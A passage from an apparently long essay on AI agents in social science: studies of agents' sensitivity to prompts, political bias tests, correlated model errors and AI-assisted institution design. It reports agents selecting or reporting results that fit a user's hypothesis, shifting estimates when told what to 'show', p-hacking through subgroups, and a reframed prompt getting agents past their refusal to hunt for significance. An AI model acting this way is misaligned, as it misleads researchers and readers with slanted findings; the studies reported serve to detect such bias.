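One addition described the agent as a social scientist who favoured tougher immigration laws and believed that immigration strongly reduces support for social policies. The other was an instruction to try other defensible approaches and select the results that best fitted the hypothesis.

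| Prompt | Claude Code: runs that found support | Codex: runs that found support |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 2 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Anti-immigration belief | 5 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Instruction to select supporting results | 18 of 20 | 5 of 20 |

The stated belief barely changed the average estimate of both agents, from −0.008 to −0.007 standard deviations, but their methods did change. Claude Code included Italy, Austria and Portugal more often, by 35 to 38 percentage points each, and Codex more often controlled for fixed differences between countries and between years. Each of these changes, taken alone, could be chance variation between one set of 20 runs and another. The change in verdicts could also be chance. Alizadeh and colleagues treat Claude Code's rise from two to five as noise, but 20 runs are too few to rule out a real increase from 10% to 25%.

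The instruction barely changed Codex's verdicts, but it raised the share of Claude Code's verdicts that supported the hypothesis from 10% to 90%. Claude Code's estimates changed much less. The share that were significantly negative, as the hypothesis predicts, rose only from 18.7% to 26.0%. In the SocSci-Repro-Bench test, however, an earlier version of Codex was more easily swayed than Claude Code.

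Claude Code was arguably just following instructions, since the user had asked it to pick the supporting results. But a reader who saw the conclusion without the prompt would think it came from a fair test.

### How a verdict can change when the estimates don't

An analyst with many estimates needs a rule for turning them into one conclusion. Suppose an agent investigates whether instant-runoff voting raises turnout and gets these invented results:

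| Elections analysed | Change in turnout (points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | +0.6 | −0.9 to +2.1 |
| Mayoral only | +1.1 | −0.6 to +2.8 |
| Council only | +0.3 | −1.4 to +2.0 |
| Large cities | +2.4 | +0.3 to +4.5 |
| Small cities | −0.4 | −2.3 to +1.5 |
| Since 2010 | +0.9 | −0.8 to +2.6 |

If the agent had committed to reporting support only when at least four of the six estimates were positive and statistically significant, it would have to report no support, because only the estimate for large cities is both. With the same estimates but no such commitment, it could write that five of the six point in the expected direction, that the effect is significant in large cities, and that the evidence therefore supports the hypothesis.

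Choosing a rule after seeing the estimates also produces false findings. Suppose the reform had no effect and the six estimates were independent. An agent using the strict rule would almost never report support. It would report support 34% of the time under a rule that required at least four positive estimates, significant or not, and 14% of the time under a rule that required at least one significantly positive estimate. An agent that reported support whenever either of these lenient rules allowed it would do so 42% of the time.

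Alizadeh and colleagues argue that this kind of omission explains why Claude Code's verdict changed. With the neutral prompt, 11 of its 20 plans included a decision rule, compared with 8 of 20 with the instruction. Among the runs without a rule, Claude Code found support in at least 10 of the 12 instructed runs and 2 of the 9 neutral runs.

Their counts suggest that omitting a rule is only part of the explanation. Since 18 instructed runs found support and only 12 lacked a rule, at least six of the eight runs that had a rule must also have found support. None of the 11 neutral runs with a rule did. Some of the rules had become easier to satisfy, as strict counting rules like the one in the example appeared in six neutral plans but only two instructed ones. Ten of the neutral conclusions also quoted a rule from the plan, while only two of the instructed ones did. A rule in the plan is therefore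 little protection unless someone checks that the conclusion applies it.

Human teams can also draw different conclusions from similar numbers. In the original immigration study, the share of a team's results that supported the hypothesis accounted for only about a third of the variation in the teams' conclusions.

### Other ways of pressing an agent

Other experiments from 2026 also found that instructions matter more than stated beliefs, but they cast doubt on the idea that only the verdict changes. For *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) ran 4,946 analyses with two Claude and two Qwen models. One of their three questions was whether Americans who watch more television news hold policy views that fit their ideology more closely. Calling the hypothesis plausible or implausible in the prompt made only a modest difference. Other prompts encouraged the agent to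 look for support, and the strongest of these encouraged something close to p-hacking. The share of analyses that supported the hypothesis differed between this prompt and the most sceptical one by 34 percentage points on the television question and by 66 points on a question about whether AI tools slow programmers down.

The encouraged agents also chose more convenient methods. On the television question they favoured simpler regressions that ignored the survey's weights, and in the study of programmers they removed outliers more often. An AI auditor that read the full record of each run rejected 57% of the analyses from the most strongly encouraged agents and 23% of those from neutral ones, but the analyses that passed still differed depending on the prompt. Auditing can filter out bad analyses, but it can't determine which of several defensible ones a neutral analyst would have picked.

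Allen and Peterson found that the wording of a request can change the estimates themselves. They invented price data for 50 hospitals, 18 of which had merged, so that they knew the true effect. Mergers raised prices by 7% to 10% in three departments and had no effect in the other three. They asked 14 models to "determine" whether mergers raise prices, to "show" that they do, or to "show" that they don't. Several leading models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, gave much lower estimates when asked to show no effect. The models that were most accurate with the neutral wording tended to shift the most. Allen and Peterson suggest that an analyst who can see many ways to analyse the data is better able to find both the right one and one that gives the result the user wants. The pattern is tentative because it comes from only 14 models, but it gives no reason to expect that more capable models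 will resist pressure better.

Much of the conflict between Allen and Peterson and Alizadeh and colleagues may come from how they measured estimates. Alizadeh and colleagues averaged all the estimates from a run, while Allen and Peterson recorded the effect reported in the final response. An agent that ran the same regressions each time but reported the estimate the user would most welcome would look stable by the first measure but not the second. Allen and Peterson also counted a conclusion of "no effect" as an estimate of zero, so some of the shifts they found in estimates may instead reflect changes in the agent's conclusion.

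The wording of a request also affects whether AI systems comply. According to Balani and Panda, Asher and colleagues (2026) found that two coding agents refused a direct request for significant results, calling it scientific misconduct, but searched for such results when the prompt described the search as a way of reporting uncertainty. AI systems don't always refuse direct requests, though. When Kawahara (2026) gave Gemini and Claude fictitious data with no significant difference between two conditions and asked for a way to make it significant, both searched through subgroups.

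Asking for harsh criticism can make a model doubt genuine effects, so it is not a safe remedy. Balani and Panda gave a model fixed summaries of statistical results, so that only its interpretation could change, and had an AI judge compare its reports with the correct reading. When the prompt demanded brutal criticism of a genuine effect, the model cast unwarranted doubt on it in 29 of 30 reports. A statistician might consider some of its objections fair, such as the small sample, so the exact figure depends on which objections the judge counted as unwarranted. When the prompt asked for signs of significance in a study too small to settle anything, all 30 reports were wrong in the direction opposite to the one the prompt encouraged, mostly because they treated the study as good evidence of no effect. Only 5 of the experiment's 480 reports made a result look better than it was.

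Fa and Culjak (2026) propose in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* that agents should mainly search for ways in which a claim can fail. To show why this is needed, they had two agents analyse the same American health survey, one to find a link between vitamin D and fewer symptoms of depression and the other to find none. Each agent reported the result it was told to find. The first estimated that an extra 10 units of vitamin D went with a depression score 0.045 points lower. The second estimated a change of +0.005 points, with a confidence interval from −0.050 to +0.060. That interval includes −0.045, so the results don't contradict each other. This complicates the proposal, because the second agent had found a less precise analysis and reported its imprecision as the absence of a link.

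### Are human analysts more biased?

The immigration study allows a comparison with human analysts, because its organisers asked the researchers for their views on immigration policy before they began. *Ideological bias in the production of research findings* (Borjas and Breznau, 2026) used those answers to study 158 researchers in 71 teams. The working-paper version, *Ideological Bias in Estimates of the Impact of Immigration*, reports that pro-immigration teams estimated more positive effects of immigration on support for social programmes, and anti-immigration teams more negative ones. Other participants also gave lower marks to the methods of teams with strong views on either side.

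This finding is disputed. In *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*, Auspurg and Brüderl (2026) reproduced the published numbers but traced the result to a coding error that had in effect excluded 80 data points from four teams that went against the pattern. Once they corrected the error, the effect of ideology was no longer statistically significant.

The comparison by Alizadeh and colleagues is also weak evidence that beliefs bias human analysts but not agents. The average estimate was −0.013 among the 24 most anti-immigration human teams and −0.001 among 24 neutral ones, and two teams in each group concluded that the hypothesis was supported. The human analysts also held their views before the study, while the agents got theirs from a sentence in a prompt, which may be a much weaker influence than a conviction. Nobody instructed the human teams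 to find support, so there is no human figure to compare with Claude Code's 90%.

A clearer difference is that an agent is easy to rerun. With the neutral prompt, Claude Code supported the hypothesis in 10% of its runs. At that rate, a user who kept rerunning the same neutral prompt would have a 52% chance of getting a supportive result within seven runs and an 88% chance within 20, even if the agent wasn't sycophantic.

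## Do models favour the views that already prevail?

A model can avoid slanting its answers towards what its user hopes to hear and still favour whatever most people in a field believe. Prevailing-view bias is the part of this tendency that the evidence doesn't justify. It is hard to measure because different causes can produce the same answer.

Ego depletion, for example, is the theory in psychology that self-control draws on a limited supply that effort uses up. As *Dead Science Walking* (2026) recounts, many experiments and review articles supported it before a large study across several laboratories failed to replicate it in 2016. Suppose a model still calls the theory well established. It may be deferring to experts but be out of date about what they think. It may be repeating the claim because texts that endorse it outnumber texts that report the failure. Or its training may have discouraged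 it from calling a respected body of research wrong. These causes predict different behaviour elsewhere:

| Cause | What a tester should observe |
|---|---|
| Justified deference to experts | The answer changes when experts change their minds, even while older texts outnumber newer ones, and strong new evidence in the prompt can also change it |
| Repetition of frequent text | The answer follows the more common version and varies with the language or wording of the question |
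| Avoidance of positions that trainers or evaluators dislike | The model refuses, hedges or softens one side's case more than the other's, and did so much less before preference training |

On most questions the expert view is also the most frequent one, so the test has to use cases that can show whether a model favours a view because experts hold it or because it appears most often. Examples include corrected errors and pairs of requests that differ only in political direction.

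### Swapping the sides

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test built from 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics, mostly from American politics. One pair covers healthcare policy, first from a Democratic and then from a Republican point of view. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether the two answers showed similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 Maverick 66%.

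Anthropic used its own model to grade its own model, but it also had GPT-5 grade a sample, and the two sets of grades agreed on 92% of pairs. The grades differed most for Llama 4. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful but didn't do what the user had asked.

A high score shows that a model treats both sides equally, not that its answers are accurate. If the evidence on a factual question favours one side, making both cases look equally strong misleads readers. Anthropic also trains Claude to answer in ways that nobody could identify as conservative or liberal, so the score partly measures whether that training worked.

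A larger outside test found a more consistent tilt. *Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, 2026) had 11 models write passages for and against positions on 14 topics in 16 languages. An AI judge compared 12,318 pairs and found that 14.5% were uneven. The uneven pairs favoured the supporting side 11.5 times as often as the opposing side, and all 11 models leaned the same way. On gender, immigration and climate change, 60% to 75% of pairs were even, compared with more than 82% on every other topic. Two other judges were stricter or more lenient about what counted as uneven, but they agreed on the direction and on which topics were least even.

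The supporting side isn't always the left-wing one, since the models also wrote for and against defence operations and national identity. Some of the tilt could therefore come from a general reluctance to argue against things. But that doesn't easily explain why the tilt is so much larger on three topics where support is the left-wing position, at least in American politics.

Some of this looks like avoidance. The opposing passages scored 0.43 points higher for hedging on a five-point scale, and models refused to write them 2.86 times as often. But most of the refusals came from three models, and the four that almost never refused were still less even-handed on the same three topics.

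Other results from the same experiment fit repetition better. Amayuelas and colleagues also asked each model for neutral passages and used a small classifier to place them between the model's own arguments for and against. Factors involving the language of the prompt accounted for 62% of the systematic variation in how far the neutral passages leaned to one side, and factors involving the choice of model for only 12%. If a model's account of climate policy rested on evidence, the language of the request should make little difference. An obvious explanation is that models learn from different texts in different languages, but the differences between languages matched measures of cultural values no better than chance. The particular translations used may also have contributed.

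Only 12% of the variation was systematic. The other 88% came from differences between prompts on the same topic in the same language, so a single answer is very weak evidence of a model's overall leaning.

Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, found that language also matters in international disputes, where models tend to support the country whose language the prompt uses. *Poli-Bias* (2026) describes a test that changes only the countries in legally equivalent scenarios. Two Qwen3.5 models rejected the premise for one country but not the other in 22.3% and 14.2% of pairs, while no other model did so in more than 2.8%. Rates this high suggest avoidance, although a model might also reject a premise because it has learned that the country did not do what the scenario describes.

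### From opinions to findings

Researchers have also tried to place models on a political scale. A report from the Manhattan Institute (2025), a free-market think tank, combined four methods, including comparing models' language with that of congressional Republicans and Democrats. It found that most chatbots leaned left, by varying amounts. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) reached a similar result by comparing models with the voting records of three parliaments.

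Developers dispute how much of this remains. OpenAI's own tests found less political bias in GPT-5 than in its earlier models, according to Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025). A model's measured position also depends on the prompt. In *Framing the Narrative* (2026), ten models changed their stance in response to different terminology, loaded premises and the user's stated ideology.

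For social science, a model's opinions matter less than whether they distort its account of the facts. Lee, Yun and colleagues tested this in *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning* (2026), using findings from leading economics and finance journals. They gave models a setting, a cause and an outcome, and asked them to predict whether the published effect was positive, negative, insignificant or mixed. They picked out cases where supporters of government intervention and supporters of free markets would expect different answers. For instance, free-market supporters would expect a higher minimum wage to reduce hiring, while supporters of intervention would expect it to sustain hiring.

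In 878 cases, the published finding agreed with what one side, interventionist or market, expected. Across 20 models, accuracy averaged 70.3% when the finding agreed with the interventionist side and 59.8% when it agreed with the market side. Seventeen models showed a gap in this direction, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 showed a small gap in the opposite direction. The gap was 20.2 points for healthcare and 1.0 for trade. When Lee and colleagues matched the cases for difficulty, the average gap fell only from 10.5 to 9.5 points.

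This is weaker evidence of ideology than it appears, because 57.7% of the 878 findings favoured the interventionist side. Imagine a simpler test with two possible answers and a model that gives each answer exactly as often as it is correct. If this model got 59.8% of the market cases right, it would wrongly give the interventionist answer in $0.402 \times 42.3\% \approx 17\%$ of all cases. To keep the totals in balance, it would have to make equally many errors in the other direction. Its accuracy on the interventionist cases would then be

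$$1-\frac{0.17}{0.577}\approx 70.5\%$$

which is almost exactly what Lee and colleagues observed. The real test had four answers, so the comparison is rough. But the models' errors also leaned only slightly towards intervention. The excess was 2.3% of all errors for the closed models and 7.3% for the open ones.

Much of the gap could therefore arise because models have learned which way published findings usually point and guess that way when unsure. Guessing this way is sensible if the published findings are right, but it is prevailing-view bias if the literature leans further that way than the evidence supports. This test can't detect that bias because its answer key comes from the same journals.

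### How far does the literature lean?

Jim Manzi, a researcher at the University of Oxford and the Manhattan Institute, tried to measure this in *The ideological orientation of academic social science research 1960–2024* (2026). Dolan describes the method in *New research finds a persistent and growing leftward tilt* (2026). Manzi used a language model to identify which of 599,194 abstracts, from 367 journals in 11 disciplines, bore on current political debates. He also used it to rate each abstract from 0 (far right) to 10 (far left), with the 2025 positions of well-known American politicians and think tanks as reference points.

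The model judged 180,311 abstracts to be politically relevant, and about 90% of these leaned left. The left-leaning abstracts made up roughly 27% of the total, since most had no bearing on current politics. Every discipline's average was left of centre in every year, and all moved further left after 1990, though economics and political science had moved slightly to the right in the 1970s and 1980s. The lean was stronger on social and cultural questions than on economic ones.

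Manzi checked the classifier on articles by openly political organisations, which it placed on the correct sides, and on theoretical mathematics papers, none of which it classified as political. These checks show that it can recognise partisan writing, but they provide less evidence about how well it separates neutral from left-leaning writing in ordinary academic abstracts. The findings depend heavily on that distinction because 90% of the relevant abstracts fall on one side. Manzi reports that the findings held when checked with other datasets and methods.

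Dolan gives several reasons to be cautious about Manzi's result. The classifier may have counted a topic such as climate change or racial justice as left-wing whatever the article found. Because abstracts advertise papers, they may use more fashionable language than the papers themselves. A view that counts as left-wing in America in 2025 may be moderate in Britain, and may have meant something else in 1965. The classifier may also have its own slant. *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) cites a study in which GPT-4 showed a slight left-leaning skew, compared with people, when it classified news sources. A slanted classifier could understate the lean by treating left-wing assumptions as neutral, or overstate it by treating certain topics as inherently left-wing. Having human readers with different politics rate a random sample of the abstracts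 would show which error is larger.

Even an exact measurement of political lean wouldn't show that the literature is wrong. A paper that finds a pollutant harms children might count as left-leaning and be correct. In *Paradigmatic Progressivism*, Smith worries that shared assumptions distort findings in the same direction, so the distortions don't cancel out as studies accumulate. Nobody knows how large these distortions are, and the dispute over whether ideology affected estimates in the immigration study shows how hard they are to establish.

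A model trained to imitate a slanted literature would probably inherit some of the slant, and training on publication records could strengthen it. But academic journals don't determine a model's politics, because pretraining uses far more text than they contain, and the Manhattan Institute cites studies in which fairly cheap further training moved a model to the left, the centre or the right. *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* attributes the bias mainly to alignment training, which teaches a model to behave as its developers intend. Politics as well as evidence can influence what developers intend. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic was publicising its model's neutrality while the Trump administration campaigned against "woke AI".

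### When the accepted answer was wrong

Claims that experts have since corrected offer a cleaner test, because the older version is often more common in the training text. In *Facts Fade Fast*, Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025) collected 512 medical questions on which an authoritative review had changed its verdict. One was whether long-term antibiotics prevent repeated urinary infections in children. Reviewers in 2011 called for better studies, and a 2019 review found that the drugs may help a little. Eight models, all now old, gave the outdated verdict in 32% to 41% of their answers.

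But there were only three possible verdicts, so random guessing would have produced the outdated one a third of the time. The models did poorly whichever set of verdicts counted as correct, and most seem not to have learned the answer. Better evidence for repetition comes from one model's open training data, where older reviews appeared more often than newer ones.

Models are better at rejecting a popular misconception when its correction is well known. *Humans are more gullible than LLMs in believing common psychological myths* (Koopman, 2025) tested 50 popular beliefs about psychology that researchers have debunked, and found that models endorsed them much less often than people did. Because articles debunking these myths are common, we would expect this result whether models repeat what is common in their training data or defer to experts.

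Training data often omits less famous corrections. Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, estimates that one widely used collection of scientific text contains about 12,200 papers that journals had retracted. For 79% of the papers in a checked sample, the collection never mentioned the retraction. Gracia did not test whether models treat those papers' findings as true, but did test five models on passages of European Union law that had contained an error and were later officially corrected.

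| What the models received | How often they chose the corrected version |
|---|---|
| A question, with no documents | 55% of the answers that committed to either version |
| Both versions, unlabelled | 53% |
| Both versions, with dates and the correction labelled | 93% (99–100% for the four larger models) |

Without labels, the models didn't favour the older version, and the four larger ones mostly chose whichever passage came second. With labels, they followed the correction almost every time. The labelled task is easy, and Gracia, who co-founded a company that sells related tools, relied on an AI model for most of the checking. Still, the result suggests a practical remedy, which is to attach retractions and failed replications to the original papers in a social science database.

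Without such links, giving a model access to the literature may not help. *Dead Science Walking* points out that a search limited to papers from before the failed replication of ego depletion would return consistently positive results.

A harder test is whether a model follows evidence that contradicts its expectations. *When Scientific Contradictions Are Lost in Translation* (Zeevi, Jensen and Strome, 2026) tested this with sets of statements that could not all be true. One answer satisfied the most statements, while another satisfied fewer but fitted what biologists would expect. When the statements appeared as plain logic, GPT-5.6 Sol chose the best-supported answer in 90% of cases and Claude Opus 5 in 96%. When the same statements appeared as reports from different laboratories, Opus 5 often chose the expected answer instead, while GPT-5.6 Sol was less affected.

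A preference for the expected answer can be reasonable, since a careful scientist also doubts a surprising report from one laboratory. But a model can reason correctly about the evidence and still set it aside because of how it reads. *Polistemics* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which models favoured evidence that confirmed what they had already learned, and did so more when the prior belief was stronger. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) links a related tendency to alignment training. Models asked to work from a document sometimes weakened its claims, for example by changing "proved" to "claims", or added a correction of their own. These changes protect readers when the document is wrong, but they would also weaken a report of a failed replication and so favour the old consensus.

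### Ten models, fewer than two opinions

A council that distrusts one model might ask ten and take comfort if they agree. How much comfort is justified depends on whether the models make the same mistakes. Suppose each of $n$ models estimates the effect of a voting reform, each estimate has an error with variance $\sigma^2$, and the errors of any two models have a correlation of $r$. The error of the average then has variance

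$$\frac{\sigma^2\,[1+(n-1)r]}{n}$$

An average of $m$ independent estimates would have an error variance of $\sigma^2/m$. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent estimates:

$$m=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

Ten models count as ten if $r$ is 0, but as only $10/6.4$, or about 1.6, if $r$ is 0.6. Adding more models then hardly helps, because $m$ cannot exceed $1/r$, which is about 1.7.

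Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to nine models from seven developers. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the majority view of 100 people counted as correct. The average error correlation was 0.39, so the nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model and a predicted rate of about 94% for independent voters of the same quality. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong on 9% of the items. Unanimous mistakes would have been extremely rare if their errors had been independent.

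Work closer to social science shows a similar pattern. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, which makes the three models equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters. The paper gives a typical correlation of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, so ten people would be equivalent to between 2.7 and 5.3 independent ones. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a vote among them scored 84.3%, less than the best model's 90.5%.

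Better models may not solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors. Models may also start to learn from one another's output. *Dead Science Walking* warns that one AI system could cite another's claim as evidence, and that the claim might then reappear as confirmation.

Researchers can calculate $r$ only from questions with known answers, a limit that matters most for political theory. For a question about justice, they have to use a value from some other task. A lean that every model shares equally on every question also wouldn't appear in $r$, because a correlation measures only how errors vary together.

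Models do not always agree, though. Alali and colleagues found that models often took opposing positions on political issues. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) describes a reanalysis of a study on how Russian television news credits officials for good economic news. Eight models labelled the same news items, and the original effect was still positive and significant with some models' labels but not with others'. The Manhattan Institute's City Journal reports an experiment in which 150 Claude agents analysed the same stock-market data. Some measured trading volume in dollars and others in shares, and the two measures moved in opposite directions.

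This kind of disagreement is useful to the council because it shows that the conclusion depends on a choice someone has to defend. Agreement is much less informative, since models that share a blind spot would also agree.

### Arguing the unpopular side

A model may still argue for an unpopular view better than most scholars would. People who reject a view tend to defend it badly, and those who hold it may fear that defending it would hurt their careers. A model has learned from writing on both sides and can produce a full argument in minutes. Anthropic wants Claude to give the best case for most viewpoints in terms that their supporters would recognise, and City Journal suggests that careful prompting could bring a wider range of perspectives into social science. The even-handedness tests give this some support. Amayuelas and colleagues found that the opposing side did worse, but the judge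 still rated about 85% of pairs equally helpful.

However, those tests measure whether a model treats two sides alike, so two equally mediocre essays would pass. None of them compares a model's essay with a scholar's. There are also fewer good arguments to learn from for views with few defenders, so the model would have to construct more of the case itself. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) suggest in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* that safety training could make models worse at questioning widely accepted ideas, a skill they call essential to philosophy, but they did not measure this effect.

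A user also has to know that an unpopular view exists before asking a model to defend it. Someone who only asks what the research shows gets the model's default answer, along with any bias it has towards the prevailing view. To test directly how well models defend unpopular views, researchers could give scholars who hold such a view unsigned essays defending it, some written by models and some by other academics, and ask which make the best case.

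## Can AI design institutions that would work?

An institution is a set of rules that people act under, such as an auction, a tax code or a constitution. A designer who assumes that people will behave in a certain way can often prove what the rules will lead to. Whether people will behave that way is an empirical question, and new rules may change how they behave. AI systems can now prove hard theorems, but proofs can establish much more about how an auction will work than about how a constitution will.

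### What an auction proof covers

Suppose a city sells a licence for a market stall by sealed bids. The highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. There are two traders, one who values the licence at 10 and one who values it at 7. If both bid those amounts, the first trader wins, pays 7 and gains 3.

Neither trader can do better by changing their bid. The first trader's bid affects who wins but not the price, which comes from the other bid. Bidding 8 instead of 10 changes nothing, and bidding 6 loses the licence and the gain of 3. The second trader could win by bidding 11, but would then pay 10 for something worth 7. The same reasoning holds for any values and any number of bidders, so an honest bid is at least as good as any other, whatever the rest do. Economists call a rule with this property strategy-proof. The rule lets the city give the licence to the trader who values it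 most without knowing anything about either business.

Now suppose the traders talk beforehand. The second trader agrees to bid 0 in return for 3 from the first, who then wins the licence and pays the city nothing. The first trader gains 7 instead of 3, and the second gains 3 instead of nothing. The proof is still correct, because it covers only bidders who act alone. Whether the traders collude depends on things outside the model, such as how well they know each other and how likely the city is to catch them. The city could set a minimum price of 5 to limit its loss, but the licence would then go unsold whenever nobody valued it at 5 or more.

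Elections are harder still, because when three or more candidates can win, every voting rule except dictatorship sometimes gives a voter a reason to misreport their preferences. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved this theorem in the 1970s, and *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) contrasts it with the guarantee for single-item auctions. In the earlier example of a hundred voters under instant runoff, A wins, which is the worst result for the 35 voters who rank C first and B second. If six of them put B first instead, C is eliminated with 29 first choices, those 29 ballots pass to B, and B beats A by 60 to 40. No AI system can get around this theorem, but it could look for rules under which misreporting seldom helps a voter.

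### A field with solvable problems

Mechanism design, the mathematical study of rules for people with private information and their own interests, is arguably the closest thing political science has to the open problems of mathematics. Its questions are precise, and a proof or a counterexample settles them. Most questions in political science can't be settled this way. For example, the finding that democracies rarely fight each other is often described as close to a law, but explaining it depends on what counts as a democracy and a war. One widely used dataset includes only conflicts with at least 1,000 battle deaths, and a different threshold might produce a different pattern to explain.

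Design questions in auction theory can have definite answers. *Optimal Multi-Item Auctions with I.I.D. Values* (Liu, Liu and Wang, 2026) studies how a seller of several items can earn the most. Suppose a buyer values each of two items at either 1 or 2, with equal probability. Selling them separately earns 2 on average, whether the price is 1 or 2 each. Selling them only as a pair for 3 earns 2.25 on average, because the buyer accepts in three cases out of four. Earlier work had found the best prices for a single buyer. The paper finds the best strategy-proof auction for any number of buyers and items when each value is either low or high. It also proves that computing the exact optimum is intractable in general when there are many possible values, even with one buyer.

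AI systems are already helping to solve problems of this kind. ChatGPT produced the first versions of several constructions for *Tight Liquid Welfare Guarantees for Auctions with Budgets* (2026), and the authors verified and largely rewrote them. *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini* (2026) describes how a Gemini model extended a theorem about auctions from fractional bids to all real numbers, and generalised a second theorem without being asked.

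Checking such proofs can take more effort than producing them. *Even more on AI and math* describes work on a problem that the blog's author had publicised since 2015, about computing the best rule that uses no randomness and pays out exactly what it takes in. *More on AI and math* reports that ChatGPT 5.5 Pro made only partial progress when the author first tried it. A colleague, Ryan O'Donnell, then suggested having it first try to prove the problem computationally hard, and it produced a proof on its first attempt, in just under an hour. The proof ran to more than seven pages, and the author, a specialist in the area, struggled to follow it. Repeated checks by AI found no errors. The author eventually found it easier to write a new proof, which took two pages and established slightly more.

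### Rules found by search

When no one has proved which rule is best, a computer can search for a good one. The survey *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026) lists automated design among the field's main developments since 2006. The search needs a measure of success and a stand-in for the people who will live under the rule.

*The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2021) used only simulated people. Between four and ten agents gathered materials, traded and built houses in a small artificial economy over ten tax years. Each agent learned by reinforcement to maximise its after-tax income, less the effort of earning it. At the same time, a simulated planner learned to set tax rates that maximised social welfare. Because each side's best choice depends on the other's, training began with highly random taxes, which taught the agents to respond to many rates before the planner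 started to optimise.

In a simple economy where everyone makes one decision, the planner arrived at almost the same taxes as economist Emmanuel Saez's formula, which is known to be optimal there. In the larger economy, it did better than the formula. With four agents, one measure of welfare was 8% higher, and the product of equality and productivity was 12% higher. The first version of the project, *The AI Economist* (2020), reported a 16% improvement in that product over the Saez tax. Compared with no tax, equality was 47% higher and productivity 11% lower, so the product was about 31% higher ($1.47 \times 0.89 \approx 1.31$). Someone who cared only about productivity would have preferred no tax. The search finds good taxes for whatever objective people choose. Zheng and colleagues warn against applying their conclusions to any real economy.

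In *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), Koster, Balaguer and colleagues let players choose between rules by voting. In their experiments at DeepMind, groups of four played an investment game for real money. In each round, one player received 10 coins and the other three each received the same number, between 2 and 10. Players could keep their coins or put them into a shared fund, which grew by 60% before a rule divided it among them. If the rule splits the fund equally, each coin contributed becomes 1.6 coins but returns only 0.4 to the person who gave it. The group gains if everyone contributes, but each player does better by keeping their own coins.

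The researchers trained neural networks to imitate how people had played and voted, then used reinforcement learning to find the division rule that won the most votes from these simulated players. New groups of people played ten rounds under this rule and ten under a rival, then voted on which to play again. A rule's chance of being chosen equalled its share of the group's votes, so nobody could gain by voting against their real preference.

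| Rival to the AI-designed rule | Votes for the AI-designed rule |
|---|---|
| Split the fund equally | 66.2% |
| Pay players in proportion to coins contributed | 60.8% |
| Pay players in proportion to the share of their own coins contributed | 54.5% |
| A rule designed for simulated rational players | 57.2% |
| People trained for about an hour to divide the fund | 63.3% |

The winning rule mostly rewarded people for how much they gave relative to what they had, but paid almost nothing to anyone who gave less than about half. It had no reliable advantage over its closest rival, which paid people by the share they contributed, when the starting coins were most unequal.

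The comparison with rational players matters for the AI Economist, whose simulated taxpayers were all rational in this sense. With equal starting coins, the two AI-designed rules did about equally well. When the starting coins were unequal, the rule designed for rational players gave most of the fund to the three poorer players. The richest player soon stopped contributing, and the poorer players lost out too. A machine-designed rule can fail because the simulated people it was designed for differ from real ones, even if the search for the rule works perfectly.

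A vote after twenty rounds of play is better evidence than a rater's opinion of a policy memo, because the voters had experienced both rules. But votes still measure popularity, and Koster and colleagues acknowledge that a system trained to win them could favour a majority at a minority's expense. They present their method as a way to develop proposals and reject the idea of "AI government". Several of them later co-wrote *Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025), which addresses the wider problem of designing rules for prices, taxes and elections.

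DeepMind researchers also applied the idea of a simulated vote to written statements. Their system, the Habermas Machine, takes short opinions from a group on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* explains that one language model drafts many possible group statements and another predicts how each member would rank them. The system combines the predicted rankings as in a ranked-choice election and shows the group the winning statement. Members write criticisms, and the system repeats the process with revised statements.

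*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments with 5,734 participants, who preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators and rated them clearer, more informative and less biased. Groups were also less divided afterwards. The simulated election contributed more to the result than any other part of the system. However, the predictions may be less accurate for people who write in non-standard English, which would give their views less weight. The experiments also measured agreement with a statement, which doesn't show that a policy would work.

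### Predicting how people play new games

Institution designers want to know how people will respond to a rule before it takes effect. *General Social Agents* (Manning and Horton, 2026) tests whether language models can predict how people will behave in games nobody has played before. Manning and Horton give a model instructions based on a theory of behaviour, adjust the mix of instructions to fit data from one game, and check that mix on related games before using it on new ones.

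The theory matters because many instructions can fit the same data. Suppose people who have $20 to share with a stranger give between $6 and $9. A model told to "pick a number between 6 and 9" reproduces this, but its answers make no sense when it has only $5 to share. A model told to be self-interested but fair might do well in both cases.

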